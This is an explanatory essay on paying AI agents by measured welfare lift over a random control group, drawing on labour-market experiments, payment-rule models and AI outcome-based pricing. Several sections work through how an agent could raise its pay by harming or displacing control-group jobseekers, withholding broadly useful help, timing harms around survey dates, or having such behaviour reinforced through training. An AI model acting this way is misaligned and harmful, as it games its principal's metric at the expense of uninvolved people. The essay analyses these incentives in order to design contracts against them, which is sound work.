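# How an AI agent paid by measured welfare lift can profit from affecting the control group, and how to design against it

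## What it means to pay an AI agent for measured lift

Payment on measured lift means paying for a service according to how much better its clients do than similar people who went without it. For example, a city employment office might hire an AI agent to help people find work by searching vacancies, drafting applications, rehearsing interviews and following up with employers. Ten thousand people register. A random draw gives 8,000 of them access to the agent, and the other 2,000 get the office's ordinary service. Six months later, the office compares the two groups' employment rates and pays a fixed sum for each percentage point by which the first group's rate is higher.

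The office is the principal, which means it pays the agent and sets the payment rule. The 8,000 are the treated people, whether or not the agent does much for any one of them. The 2,000 are the control group, or holdout, whose results serve as the baseline. Lift is the average measured welfare of the treated people minus that of the control group. Welfare here is a crude measure, one for a person with a job and zero for a person without, so if 46% of the treated people and 40% of the control group are in work, the lift is six percentage points. The money goes to whichever company runs the agent. But if that company trains or tunes the agent to earn more, the payment rule shapes what the agent does, much as a commission shapes what a salesman does.

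### What the difference in averages measures

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment through potential outcomes, a framework that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s and Donald Rubin in the 1970s. Each jobseeker *i* has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1) if the agent may serve that person, and Yᵢ(0) if it may not. The agent's benefit to that person is the difference, Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), but nobody can observe both outcomes. The random draw makes it possible to estimate the average benefit. Because chance alone decides who is in which group, the two groups would have done equally well without the agent, apart from sampling error. The control group's average can therefore stand in for how the treated group would have done without the agent.

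There is an assumption buried in the notation. To write Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) at all is to suppose that person *i*'s result depends on *i*'s own assignment and on nobody else's. With tⱼ for the assignment of person *j*, the supposition is

Yᵢ(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = Yᵢ(tᵢ).

This is the no-interference assumption. It is one half of the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA; the other half is, roughly, that the treatment comes in only one version. Interference is any way in which the equation fails, which happens easily in a job market. Suppose Ana and Ben both apply for the one opening at a warehouse, and the agent improves Ana's application. Ben's chances drop even though he never meets the agent. He now has two untreated outcomes, one if Ana gets help and one if she doesn't. Two people who affect each other have four potential outcomes each. Ten thousand people who might all affect each other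 have 2 to the power of 10,000 each, and no experiment can estimate all of those without further assumptions.

Suppose that 42% of everyone on the register would have found work if the city had never hired the agent. Then the treated group, at 46%, gained four points because of the agent, and the control group, at 40%, lost two. The office pays for six points, although the treated group gained only four. In general, the lift equals the change the agent causes in the treated group minus the change it causes in the control group, so it equals the treated group's gain only when the agent has no effect on the control group's rate. Conversely, if treated people pass good leads on to friends in the control group and raise that group's rate to 43%, the office pays for three points although the treated group gained four.

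The office cannot distinguish these cases because it observes only the 46 and the 40. It cannot observe the 42, which is the figure for the city without the agent, because everyone on the register lives in the city with the agent. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the wrong difference more precise.

### Why a principal would want to pay on lift

The obvious alternative is to pay for results, so much per client in work, and to dispense with the control group. Its defect is well known in social policy. MDRC's *Making the Most of Pay for Success*, a brief that the American research organisation published in March 2017, works through a programme for teenagers detained in New York City's Rikers Island jail. Private investors put up the money, and the city was to repay them if fewer of the teenagers came back. The parties reckoned that if the programme cut returns by 10%, it would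 have to serve more than 9,200 people within four years to save the city a meaningful amount. The city could have agreed to pay for every participant who stayed out. Many would have stayed out anyway, though, and the city would have paid for them too. So the evaluation picked a comparison group that any change in policing or court practice would hit in the same way, and the deal looked at the difference. (MDRC does not describe that group as a random one.)

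Paying for results can cause harm as well as waste money. A 2003 study by David Dranove and co-authors found that after New York's health department published hospitals' death rates, severely ill patients fared much worse, because hospitals had a reason to operate on the healthiest. In *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023) start from that finding and ask which payment would have avoided this harm. In their model, a principal chooses a reward, and an agent then decides whom to treat to maximize the expected reward. They measure each reward by its regret, which is the welfare gain from the best available treatment rule minus the gain from the rule the agent picks, with both gains relative to treating nobody.

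They compare three rewards. In the formulas below, Tᵢ is 1 if the agent treats person *i* and 0 if not, Yᵢ is that person's outcome, and μ̂₀(Xᵢ) is the principal's estimate of the average outcome without treatment for people with characteristics Xᵢ.

| Reward | Formula | Whom the agent treats | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treated outcome | Σ YᵢTᵢ / Σ Tᵢ | Only the type of person with the best result under treatment | No upper limit |
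| Average effect on the treated | Σ (Yᵢ − μ̂₀(Xᵢ))Tᵢ / Σ Tᵢ | Only the type with the largest gain | At most the best achievable welfare gain |
| Total treatment effect | Σ (Yᵢ − μ̂₀(Xᵢ))Tᵢ | Everyone who gains | Zero |

An invented example shows where the results come from. Suppose the register holds three types of jobseeker, with 1,000 of each. With the agent's help, 90% of the first type find work, compared with 88% without it. The figures are 60% and 40% for the second type, and 30% and 20% for the third. If the reward is the average outcome among the people treated, the agent serves only the first type, because they are the most likely to find work, and adds 20 jobs. If the reward is the average lift over the baseline, the agent serves only the second type and adds 200 jobs. It leaves out the third type because their 10-point lift would pull its average below 20 points. If the reward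 is the total lift, the agent serves all three types and adds 320 jobs.

The first reward has no upper limit on its regret because it ignores the baseline. The reward stays the same however badly people do when the agent chooses not to treat them. It can even lead the agent to treat people whom treatment harms, as long as they still do well enough afterwards to keep the average high.

Wang and colleagues also tested the three rewards on clinical records from 300 horses with colic, some of which had surgery, and from 7,264 patients in a stroke trial, where the choice was between aspirin alone and aspirin with heparin. On the horses, with survival scored as plus one and death as minus one, the total-effect reward produced an average gain of 0.148 per case, the average-effect reward 0.008, and the average-treated-outcome reward about zero. The rewards ranked in the same order for the stroke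 patients, with much smaller gains. Both exercises used a fitted statistical model in place of the true potential outcomes, so the results illustrate the incentives but don't measure how any hospital behaves.

The zero in the table holds only if the principal knows as much about each patient as the agent does. An agent that knows more can pick out patients who would have done better than the principal's estimate without any help, and be paid for the difference. Wang and colleagues show that regret is then less than twice the average error the principal makes by not seeing what the agent sees. Regret can still be large. In the stroke data, a principal who applied one baseline to all patients and paid on the total effect left patients worse off on average than if the agent had treated none of them (a score of −0.049). Adjusting the baseline for age and sex lowered the score to −0.064.

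The main reason to use a random holdout is that it removes both difficulties. The employment office assigns people to the groups, and the average covers all 8,000 treated people, including any the agent neglects. Because that number is fixed, the average effect and the total effect differ only by a constant factor, so the agent gains nothing by helping only the best prospects. The agent also no longer profits from private knowledge about jobseekers, because random assignment spreads easy and hard cases evenly across the two groups. This protection is lost if the contract averages only over clients the agent chose to work with. Otherwise, in this model, a lift payment is about as good as a payment rule can be, because the agent earns the most by doing the most good.

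### What the proofs leave out

Wang and colleagues assume SUTVA, which rules out interference between patients, and their agent can choose only whom to treat. A patient it leaves untreated does exactly as well as that patient would have done without the agent. This is a reasonable simplification for their question, which is about hospitals that pick their patients, but it excludes an agent that changes how untreated people fare.

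The paper comes close to this problem when it notes that the agent could affect the baseline if the principal estimated it from the agent's own untreated patients. The agent chooses who remains untreated, so those patients are unrepresentative. Randomisation prevents this selection, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing the results of people in the control group. The zero-regret theorem therefore gives the employment office no assurance if its 8,000 clients and 2,000 holdouts want the same jobs.

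The principal also can't avoid the problem by doing without a baseline. An appendix to the same paper proves that any reward that ignores untreated outcomes leads to unbounded regret, except for rewards under which the agent never treats anyone. The most convenient unbiased baseline is a group of people who live alongside the clients, where the agent can affect them. Wang and colleagues also mention using outside records, such as earlier clinical trials. These are harder for the agent to affect but also harder for the principal to trust, because they are valid only if untreated people with the same characteristics do equally well in both settings and the records cover every kind of person the agent might serve.

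### How close practice had come by October 2026

Vendors of AI agents increasingly charge by result. *Outcome-Based Pricing*, a September 2026 blog post by the security company Entrust, calls the model "still emerging" and gives a resolved customer-service case as a typical billable result. Most published prices are for customer service. Futurum's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* describes Salesforce as by far the largest vendor to adopt such pricing, after smaller firms such as Decagon, Intercom and Zendesk. According to The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*, Zendesk's prices, introduced in April 2026, are about $2 for each case the software resolves, or about $1.50 on a committed volume. Zendesk's plans include a free allowance before the charge begins, according to SaaStr, a trade publication for software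 companies.

Buyers have been less keen on outcome-based pricing than sellers. Activant Capital, an investment firm, cites a survey by the bank Piper Sandler in which 7% of enterprises preferred it, while 16% preferred paying purely by consumption. Activant also reports that Intercom cut the price of its agent, Fin, from $2 to $0.99 per resolution and then redefined the unit it charges for.

All of these arrangements pay on outcomes, which is different from paying on lift. A fee per resolved case doesn't subtract the cases that would have been resolved anyway. The vendor bills even if the customer would have found the answer on a help page, which is the Rikers Island problem on a smaller scale. But the formula has no control group, so the vendor can't profit when a control group does badly. Disputes over such contracts are about what counts as a unit. *The Pricing Conundrum* finds it much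 harder to settle what counts as a resolution, and what evidence both sides will accept, than to agree that the customer is buying resolutions. Advertising may be heading the same way. In *A “Pay-For-Performance” Ad Industry?*, Miller discusses the agency group WPP's signal that it will tie fees to measurable sales and brand performance, and argues that such deals need an independent referee. Miller is a partner at an analytics firm, so he has an interest in the answer, but it is hard to see how the parties would manage without a referee.

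Retail comes closest to paying AI for lift. Monetizely's *Conversion-Based Pricing for Retail AI Personalization* recommends performance fees for AI that tailors what shoppers see, because holdout groups make the software's contribution to revenue fairly easy to isolate. This is a consultancy's advice to vendors, not evidence of a signed contract. Alhena's *How to Measure Incremental Revenue from AI*, a guide from a company that sells an AI shopping assistant, recommends giving the assistant to a random 80% or 90% of shoppers and withholding it from the rest. The guide uses this comparison to measure value, not to set a fee. It reasons that the AI must have caused any gap in revenue between the groups, since they differ only in their exposure to it. That is correct, but the gap can overstate the retailer's gain. If an assistant steers its users to the last discounted items in stock, it creates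 a gap partly by leaving less for other shoppers, and the retailer's revenue rises by much less than the gap.

Researchers have randomised access to AI many times without tying payment to the result. In these experiments, called human uplift studies, some participants get an AI system, others do not, and the researchers compare how well each group performs a task. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 16 people who run them, and discusses 16 studies, 15 of them randomised. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than a thousand. The studies measured performance rather than client welfare. Seven looked, at least in part, at whether AI could help an attacker do serious harm, and the others covered fields such as software engineering and medicine.

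These researchers already worried about interference. They described spillovers, where participants in the same class or workplace share what they have learned from the AI, and contamination, where members of the control group use an AI system against the rules. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, in which people who do not get the drug can seldom obtain it elsewhere. In both cases the participants cause the interference, and where the AI helps, this usually raises the control group's outcomes and shrinks the measured difference. An agent paid for lift would have an interest in lowering the control group's outcomes and widening the difference. The interviewees did not discuss an AI system that acts on the control group itself.

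There appears to be no public record of an AI agent that was paid on lift and harmed its control group. That is weak evidence of safety, because this arrangement has hardly been tried. There also seems to be no published contract that ties an AI agent's fee to a randomised holdout, although funders have tied payment to a randomised comparison outside AI, as in the Village Enterprise impact bond for a poverty programme in East Africa. The case for concern therefore has to rest on the payment formula, on what people and firms have done under similar incentives, and on what AI systems have done in other settings.

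## Work out what the payment formula rewards

The employment office pays a fixed sum for each percentage point of lift. Let that sum be $80,000. One point among 8,000 treated people is 80 jobs, so the contract offers $1,000 for each job the agent appears to have added. More generally, suppose N people register, the random draw assigns a share p of them to treatment, and the office pays a rate b per unit of welfare. Then

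Pay = b × pN × (average welfare of the treated − average welfare of the controls).

Each average is a total divided by a head count, which is pN for the treated people and (1 − p)N for the control group. With T and C for the two totals, the formula becomes

Pay = b × [T − (p/(1 − p)) × C].

The payment formula adds each unit of welfare in the treated group once and subtracts each unit in the control group p/(1 − p) times. At the employment office, p is 0.8, so each unit in the control group is subtracted four times.

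| Change | Effect on pay | At the employment office | Jobs in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treated person gains a job | +b | +$1,000 | +1 |
| A control person loses a job | +b × p/(1 − p) | +$4,000 | −1 |
| A job moves from a control person to a treated person | +b/(1 − p) | +$5,000 | 0 |
| A control person gains a job | −b × p/(1 − p) | −$4,000 | +1 |

The third row is the sum of the first two, since b + b × p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − p).

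Each control person has fourfold weight because there are four treated clients for every control. When one control loses a job, the control group's employment rate falls by 0.05 percentage points. The office infers that four fewer of its 8,000 clients would have found work on their own, and it pays the agent for four more jobs. When a control loses a job by chance, good luck elsewhere in the group tends to offset the error, but nothing offsets the error from a job loss that the agent caused.

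Dividing the pay by b gives the number of jobs the office pays for, which exceeds the true gain across the whole register by N times the control group's average loss. In the earlier example, the treated group gained four percentage points, or 320 jobs, and the control group lost two, or 40 jobs, so the register as a whole gained 280 jobs. The office paid for 480, an excess of 200, which equals the 10,000 people on the register times the control group's two-point loss.

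The agent can profit by making its own clients worse off. Suppose an employer is about to hire three clients and one person from the control group, and the agent talks the employer out of hiring anyone. The agent loses $3,000 on the clients and gains $4,000 on the control group, while four people stay unemployed. The agent profits whenever its clients lose less than p/(1 − p) units for each unit the control group loses. Tournaments can create a similar incentive. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, points out that a player rewarded by rank would give up a little of its own score to inflict a large loss on an opponent.

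### Why a small holdout raises the stakes

Withholding a useful service is costly and unpopular, so principals tend to want a small holdout, such as the 10% or 20% in Alhena's guide for retailers. The table below shows how the incentive changes with the holdout share. The last two columns assume a register of 10,000 people and a rate of $1,000 per job.

| Holdout share | Pay for harm, as a multiple of pay for help | Pay for a transfer, as a multiple of pay for help | Control jobs lost when the control rate falls one point | Extra pay for that fall |
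|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 50 | $50,000 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 20 | $80,000 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 | $90,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 1 | $99,000 |

Shrinking the holdout from 50% to 1% roughly doubles the pay for lowering the control group's employment rate by a point, and it cuts the number of people who must lose their jobs from 50 to one. A principal who keeps the holdout small so that few people go unserved therefore makes each person in it a far more profitable target. The harm is also harder to detect. With 100 people in the control group and an underlying employment rate of 42%, the standard error of the measured rate is about five points, so the one-point drop from a single lost job can't be distinguished from chance. With 2,000 people, the standard error is about one point.

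This matters most when the agent can single out people in the control group. The holdout share makes much less difference when the harm is diffuse. For example, if the agent sends employers so many applications that they stop reading unsolicited ones, everyone without an agent may do slightly worse. The agent then earns the amount in the last column for each point the control rate drops.

The formula also rewards displacement that isn't aimed at the control group. Suppose the agent gets a client a job that would otherwise have gone to a random other person on the register. With probability p the loser is another client, and the pay doesn't change. With probability 1 − p the loser is in the control group, and the pay rises by b/(1 − p). The expected reward is exactly b, whatever the holdout share. So the agent earns as much, on average, for moving an existing job from one person to another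 as for finding a client a job nobody else would have filled.

An even split between treatment and control removes the extra weight on the control group, but the agent can still profit by making that group worse off. One contract with a human provider, launched in 2017, had such a split. Village Enterprise's *First Development Impact Bond in Poverty Alleviation* (2022) describes how American and British aid agencies and an anonymous fund put up $4.28 million to pay for increases in consumption and assets among very poor households in Kenya and Uganda. The evaluator, IDinsight (2022), compared 241 treatment villages with 241 control villages, and its findings determined the final payments. If the two groups had equal numbers of households, a dollar lost by a control household would have widened the measured gap as much as a dollar gained by a treated one.

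The gap was also small compared with what either group consumed. The Government Outcomes Lab's *Village Enterprise Development Impact Bond evaluation findings* reports that treated households consumed $9.90 a month more than control households, or 6.3%, which puts control households at about $157 a month. If the control average had fallen by one dollar, or less than 1%, the gap would have widened by a tenth. This calculation is not evidence that such a fall took place, and a programme that helps people start businesses has few ways to make distant households poorer on purpose. But an agent with a modest true effect needs only a slight change in the baseline to raise its pay noticeably.

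### Help that reaches everyone earns nothing

The last row of the first table is easy to overlook because it involves no harm. Suppose the agent could publish a free guide to local employers that would get one extra person in every hundred into work, among clients and non-clients alike. The guide would add 80 jobs in the treated group and 20 in the control group. The agent would gain $80,000 (80 × $1,000) and lose $80,000 (20 × $4,000), so it would earn nothing from the guide. If it puts the guide behind a client-only login, the city gets 80 jobs instead of 100 and the agent earns $80,000.

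*Incentive-Compatible Experimental Design* (Toulis, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) derives a similar incentive for two marketing firms competing for a contract. In the model, a company randomly assigns potential customers to the two firms. Each firm aims a promotion at a separate set of people, and word of mouth carries it to both groups of customers. A firm's campaign produces purchases at rate λ among its own customers and at rate γλ′ among its rival's, where γ runs from zero (no interference) to one. The company hires the firm whose customers buy more on average.

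A firm's chance of winning rises with λ and falls with γλ′, so each firm looks for a campaign that spreads only among its own customers. The company wants to find the firm with the highest λ + λ′, because the winner will eventually serve the whole market. The comparison group here is served by a rival instead of being left unserved, but the conflict is the same, because the company values spillover that lowers the firm's chance of winning.

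### How the result changes with the terms of the contract

Dropping the number treated from the formula does not change how much the agent earns from a control person's loss relative to a treated person's gain. If the office pays a sum B per unit of lift, however many people the agent serves, then a unit gained by a treated person earns B/(pN) and a unit lost by a control person earns B/((1 − p)N). The ratio of the second to the first is still p/(1 − p). The two contracts are identical at the employment office because the random draw fixes the number treated at 8,000. They differ if the agent can turn clients away and the average leaves those people out, because the agent can then pick only the best responders, as in the model of Wang and colleagues. Paying on lift alone therefore adds a selection problem without reducing the incentive to harm the control group.

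The office might save money by surveying only 200 of the 2,000 controls. If the agent doesn't know which 200, its expected reward for each job lost is still $4,000, because the person who loses the job has a one-in-ten chance of being surveyed and, if surveyed, moves the measured rate ten times as much. If the agent does know, each job lost among those 200 people is worth $40,000, and it can help the other 1,800 without reducing its reward. Keeping the sample secret therefore removes the extra reward for targeting but not the basic incentive to do harm. Oesterheld notes something similar about tournaments, where harming a random opponent is worth less as the field grows, unless the top contenders can recognise each other.

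Knowing dates can give the agent the same advantage as knowing names. If the agent knows that the office will measure employment at six months, it only has to delay a control person's job until after then.

A cap on pay limits the total reward for harm, because once the lift reaches the cap, neither helping clients nor harming controls earns anything more. Below the cap, the agent still looks for the easiest way to raise the lift. Suppose pay stops rising at a lift of six points and the agent has produced four by helping clients. It can earn the last two by finding jobs for 160 more clients or by making 40 people in the control group lose their jobs.

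Thresholds are more dangerous. Suppose the office instead pays a single bonus of $400,000 for a lift of at least five points, and the agent is heading for 4.9. Eight more jobs among the clients would close the gap, but so would two fewer in the control group, so the agent would gain $200,000 for each job lost. An agent far below the threshold gains nothing from small harms, but it has a reason to gamble. Toulis and his co-authors give an example of this in a winner-take-all contest. A weak firm can choose between an average profit of 2 with a variance of 20 and an average of 1.5 with a variance of 100, and its rival averages 9. The second option has a lower average but gives the firm a better chance of winning. An agent well short of its bonus might likewise try something with unpredictable effects on the control group, since it has no bonus to lose if that group benefits.

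Harm may of course cost more than help. Suppose the cost of each extra unit rises in proportion to the amount already done, so that the marginal cost is αx after x units of help to clients and βy after y units of harm to controls. An agent that maximises its profit helps until αx = b and harms until βy = b × p/(1 − p). Total welfare rises only if x is greater than y, which requires

β/α > p/(1 − p).

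For the agent to do any net good, the cost of harm must therefore rise more than four times as steeply as the cost of help with a 20% holdout, and more than 99 times as steeply with a 1% holdout. This condition doesn't depend on the rate b, so a more generous contract increases help and harm in the same proportion.

The rate does matter if even the first act of harm carries a fixed cost, such as legal risk. With a 20% holdout and a fixed cost of $10,000 per lost job, an agent paid $1,000 per job would lose money by causing harm, because it would earn only $4,000 for each lost job. If the office triples the rate, the agent would earn $12,000, which is more than the cost.

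Fines work in the same way, but a low chance of detection weakens them. If the office catches one case in twenty, the fine must exceed $80,000 per lost job to outweigh a $4,000 reward. With a 1% holdout, the fine would have to be nearly $2 million.

An agent's attitude to risk can also change the result. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that AI companies try to make their systems risk-averse about resources, so that the systems prefer a likely payment for cooperating to an unlikely prize for rebelling. Risk aversion could similarly discourage an agent from harming the control group. Suppose harming a control person earns the agent $4,000 but carries a 5% chance of a $60,000 fine, for an expected profit of $1,000. A risk-averse agent would rather help a client for a certain $1,000. But this depends on harm being the riskier choice, and often it isn't. Withholding a useful guide from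 the control group carries almost no risk, while trying to find work for a particular client can easily fail.

### Whether the agent means the harm

An agent that can read its contract can do this algebra and may then try to lower the control group's results, even if it bears those people no ill will. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences. An agent that only wants the money harms the control group as a means, so it should stop once the harm no longer pays, for example after the survey date or once the lift has reached the cap, whereas a spiteful agent would carry on. The office could look for this difference by comparing how the agent treats people outside its care before and after the measurement.

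An agent can also learn to cause harm without working out that harm raises its payment. In reinforcement learning, training strengthens whatever behaviour has earned more reward. If some versions of the agent happen to leave the control group worse off, they earn more, and training favours them. The company's staff can produce the same result by keeping whichever version shows the best lift. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers it plausible that flawed reinforcement learning will select for misaligned motivations. Macé and his co-authors argue more specifically that when training selects agents for doing better than others, a preference for harming others can emerge because it is a direct proxy for a high score.

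How quickly an agent could learn this from lift depends on how much data it gets. At the employment office, the standard error of the lift is about 1.2 points, so the advantage of a version of the agent that lowers the control rate by one point would be hard to detect from a single contract. Averaged over 25 similar contracts, the standard error falls to about a quarter of a point, and the advantage would start to be detectable. A company with one client and one payment a year is unlikely to train its agent into this behaviour by accident, but a company with hundreds of contracts might.

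Even if the agent only helps its clients, it may favour kinds of help that come at other people's expense. Suppose it can send a client either to a growing firm that will hire every qualified applicant or to a warehouse with one opening. The client gets a job either way. The first placement earns the agent $1,000, and the second earns it $5,000 if the applicant who would otherwise have been hired is in the control group.

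That outcome becomes more likely if the agent keeps clients from applying for the same vacancies. This looks like good service and may be. But then whenever a client beats someone else on the register to a job, that person is in the control group, so the agent earns b/(1 − p) for the transfer instead of the average of b. An instruction not to harm the control group might restrain an agent that planned to harm it, but it would do little here, because every placement is a legitimate attempt to find a client a job.

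## Check for crowding out in jobs and marketplaces

Displacement happens when treated people gain something scarce that untreated people would otherwise have had. It can happen even if the agent intends no harm and doesn't know who is in the control group. Suppose 200 people are looking for work in a town with 100 vacancies. The agent takes 180 of them as clients, and the other 20 are the control group. Without the agent, employers would hire half of each group, or 90 clients and 10 controls. With it, the clients' applications are better and arrive sooner, and employers hire 96 clients and four controls.

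| | Hired without the agent | Hired with the agent | Change in the hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 treated people | 90 (50%) | 96 (53%) | +3 points |
| 20 controls | 10 (50%) | 4 (20%) | −30 points |
| All 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 0 |

The measured lift is 33 percentage points, and the control group's loss accounts for 30 of them. At $1,000 for each job the agent appears to have added, the town pays $60,000 for 60 jobs, although employers filled exactly as many posts as they would have without the agent. Only six jobs moved from the control group to the treated group, and each earned the agent $10,000, which is b/(1 − p) with a 10% holdout.

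These figures follow from assuming that the two groups share the 100 jobs in proportion to the strength of their applications, and that the agent makes each client's application count as much as 2⅔ ordinary ones. For example, 180 clients count as 480 people against 20 controls, so they get 96% of the jobs.

| People treated, out of 200 | Treated people hired | Untreated people hired | Measured lift |
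|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 27% | 45 points |
| 150 | 59% | 22% | 37 points |
| 180 | 53% | 20% | 33 points |
| 200 | 50% | (nobody is untreated) | (no comparison) |

As the agent takes on more clients, those clients compete more with one another and each gains less, while people without the agent lose more. Once everyone has the agent, half of them find work, the same share as before it arrived. A town that relied on the lift from any of the first three rows would wrongly expect a large benefit from giving the agent to everyone.

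### When better job-hunting creates jobs

A fixed number of vacancies is an extreme assumption. When hiring becomes easier, firms may hire more people, in which case the clients can gain without taking jobs from others. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) uses a model of job search to determine when this happens.

The model turns on the tightness of the labour market, θ, which is the number of vacancies divided by the total search effort of the unemployed. An untreated jobseeker finds work at a rate f(θ), which is higher when the market is tighter. A treated jobseeker searches more productively and finds work at the rate e × f(θ), with e greater than one. Untreated people are therefore worse off only if the programme lowers θ, and that depends on employers. A firm hires until the output of one more worker just covers the cost of employing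 and recruiting that worker:

αanᵅ⁻¹ = w₀ + c(r + s)/q(θ)

The left side is the output of an extra worker when n people are employed, where a measures productivity and α measures how slowly that output falls as n rises. On the right, w₀ is the cost of employing someone, and the last term is the cost of recruitment. This last cost depends on the cost c of keeping a vacancy open, the interest rate r, the rate s at which jobs end, and the chance q(θ) of filling a vacancy, which is lower in a tighter market.

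If α equals one, an extra worker always produces the same amount, so the left side is constant and only one value of θ can satisfy the equation. When clients search harder, firms open enough new vacancies to bring θ back to that value, and nobody loses. Older models of unemployment usually assume this. If α is less than one, perhaps because a firm can't quickly add managers or machines, each extra worker produces less than the last. Firms still hire more people, but they don't open enough vacancies to absorb all the extra search, so θ falls and untreated people take longer to find work. At the extreme, firms add no jobs however easy hiring becomes, which is the case of the 200 people competing for 100 posts.

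The model predicts more displacement where treated people make up a larger share of those competing for the same jobs. It also predicts more displacement when demand for labour is weak, because a shortage of jobs then limits employment more than poor job searching does.

### What happened to untreated jobseekers in France

Crépon and his co-authors had unusually good data for testing this. In 2007 the French labour ministry began to pay private agencies to help graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Each client had a dedicated caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week. An agency received 25% of its fee when a client enrolled, 40% when the client signed a contract for more than six months, and 35% if the client was still employed six months later. The maximum fee was between €1,600 and €2,100 per client. The agencies were paid for results,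 so they gained nothing directly when untreated people did badly.

The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned one area each to offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its eligible jobseekers. They then randomly chose which jobseekers would get the offer. The areas without the programme showed how people would have done if nobody had received help, which the employment office in the earlier example could not observe.

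The table shows results after eight months for people who did not report having a job at the start. The outcome is stable work, meaning a permanent contract or a fixed-term one of at least six months. "Weak markets" covers people in areas with above-median unemployment who became eligible between April and July 2008, as the recession arrived.

| Difference in the share with stable work | All markets | Weak markets | Other markets |
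|---|---|---|---|
| Offered help, compared with people in the same area not offered it (the lift) | +2.5 points | +6.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Not offered help, compared with areas without the programme | −2.1 points | −7.7 points | −0.9 points |
| Offered help, compared with areas without the programme | +0.3 points | −1.1 points | +0.6 points |

Each figure in the last row is the sum of the two above it, apart from rounding. Across all markets, more than four-fifths of the lift came from losses among untreated people. If the ministry had paid on lift, it would have paid over four times as much per person in weak markets as elsewhere, even though people offered help in weak markets did no better than similar people in places without the programme.

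The 2.1-point loss has a standard error of 1.3 points, so it could be chance. The loss in weak markets is firmer, at more than twice its standard error. Displacement showed up clearly only among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. For fixed-term contracts alone, the estimated loss across all markets was 1.3 points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

The study could not determine whether displacement grows with the treated share. The estimated loss of stable work was 1.2 percentage points in areas that offered help to 25% of eligible jobseekers and 3.9 points in areas that offered it to 75%. For fixed-term contracts alone, the loss was 1.5 points in the 25% areas and 0.6 points in the 75% areas. Neither difference was statistically significant. Crépon and his colleagues suggest that the test may have been too weak. Eligible graduates made up only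 19% of young jobseekers on average, so moving from 25% to 75% raised the treated share of all young jobseekers by less than ten percentage points. In occupations where graduates competed mainly with other graduates, the estimated loss of fixed-term contracts was about three times as large, as the model would predict, but the loss of stable work overall was not.

Some of the people who lost out were probably in the treated group, because only 43% of the unemployed people offered help enrolled. The researchers estimate that enrolment raised a person's chance of stable work by 3.6 points compared with an area without the programme. If the other 57% lost 2.1 points, as untreated people nearby did, the average gain for the whole group would be about 0.4 points, close to the 0.3 in the table. J-PAL, a research network, gives the same explanation for the small overall effect in its 2013 summary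 of the study.

For every 1,000 people who enrolled, 36 found stable work within eight months because of the programme. The same regions had about 2,300 untreated people for every 1,000 enrolled, and the estimates imply that 48 of them missed out on stable work as a result. Comparing enrolled and untreated people within those regions alone would have credited the programme with 57 jobs. Crépon and his colleagues warn against taking the net loss of 12 jobs seriously, since zero is well within the margin of error, but they could not rule out that the programme created no jobs overall. In the 2013 published version, they conclude that it "had very little net benefits".

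By 12 months, the advantage in stable work had disappeared. The programme seems mostly to have helped some people find jobs sooner while others waited longer. The survey date in a lift contract therefore matters, because a payer who measured at eight months would have paid for a lift when there was little or no lift left by 12 months.

The caseworkers don't seem to have achieved this by putting clients ahead of others for particular jobs. Clients had more meetings and more help with CVs and interviews, but not significantly more help identifying job offers. The researchers suggest that the programme mainly kept people searching. So even ordinary encouragement may displace other jobseekers when jobs are short.

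There are also hints about what stronger incentives do. The paper reports, only in a footnote, that for-profit agencies seemed better at placing clients than non-profit ones, and that displacement was correspondingly larger in the regions where for-profit agencies won the contracts. The two types of agency may have worked in different labour markets, though. When the ministry offered a separate, more profitable contract in July 2008, the private firms almost stopped serving the experiment's new clients and began enrolling people from its control groups in the better-paid programme. Both observations suggest that providers respond quickly to what they are paid for, though neither shows an agency causing displacement on purpose.

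Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Crépon and his colleagues cite two studies that found little or no displacement, a British study of a programme for unemployed young people and a study of an online labour market. They also cite a Danish experiment that hinted at substantial harm to untreated people. Most of this earlier work did not randomise how many people in each market received help, so other differences between markets could have hidden displacement or looked like it.

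All of these programmes relied on people, so applying the findings to AI agents takes some inference. Even where the French agencies could approach every eligible jobseeker, their clients were probably less than a tenth of the young people looking for work. An AI agent that costs little to run could serve most of them, and the model then predicts larger losses for those it didn't serve. But an AI agent could also search far more widely than a caseworker, and if it found and filled vacancies that few people apply for, it would displace hardly anyone.

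### Who is scarce, buyers or sellers

In an online marketplace, treated and untreated people often compete for the same item. Blake and Coey's *Why Marketplace Experimentation Is Harder Than It Seems* (2014) examined an email marketing experiment at eBay in which treated and control users could bid in the same auctions. An auction for one item has one winner, so if an email brings in a treated user who wins, another bidder loses, and that bidder may be in the control group. Holtz and Aral's *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) reports that Blake and Coey concluded the simple comparison of users overstated the campaign's effect by a factor of about two. A contract that paid on that comparison would have paid about twice what the campaign was worth.

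Blake and Coey's remedy was to compare auctions where most bidders were treated with auctions where most were controls, instead of comparing individual people. This deals with competition within an auction, but Holtz and Aral point out that it can miss competition between auctions. Someone who loses a camera to a treated bidder may then outbid another person for a similar camera in another auction. The method also needs a natural unit, such as an auction, and many markets lack one.

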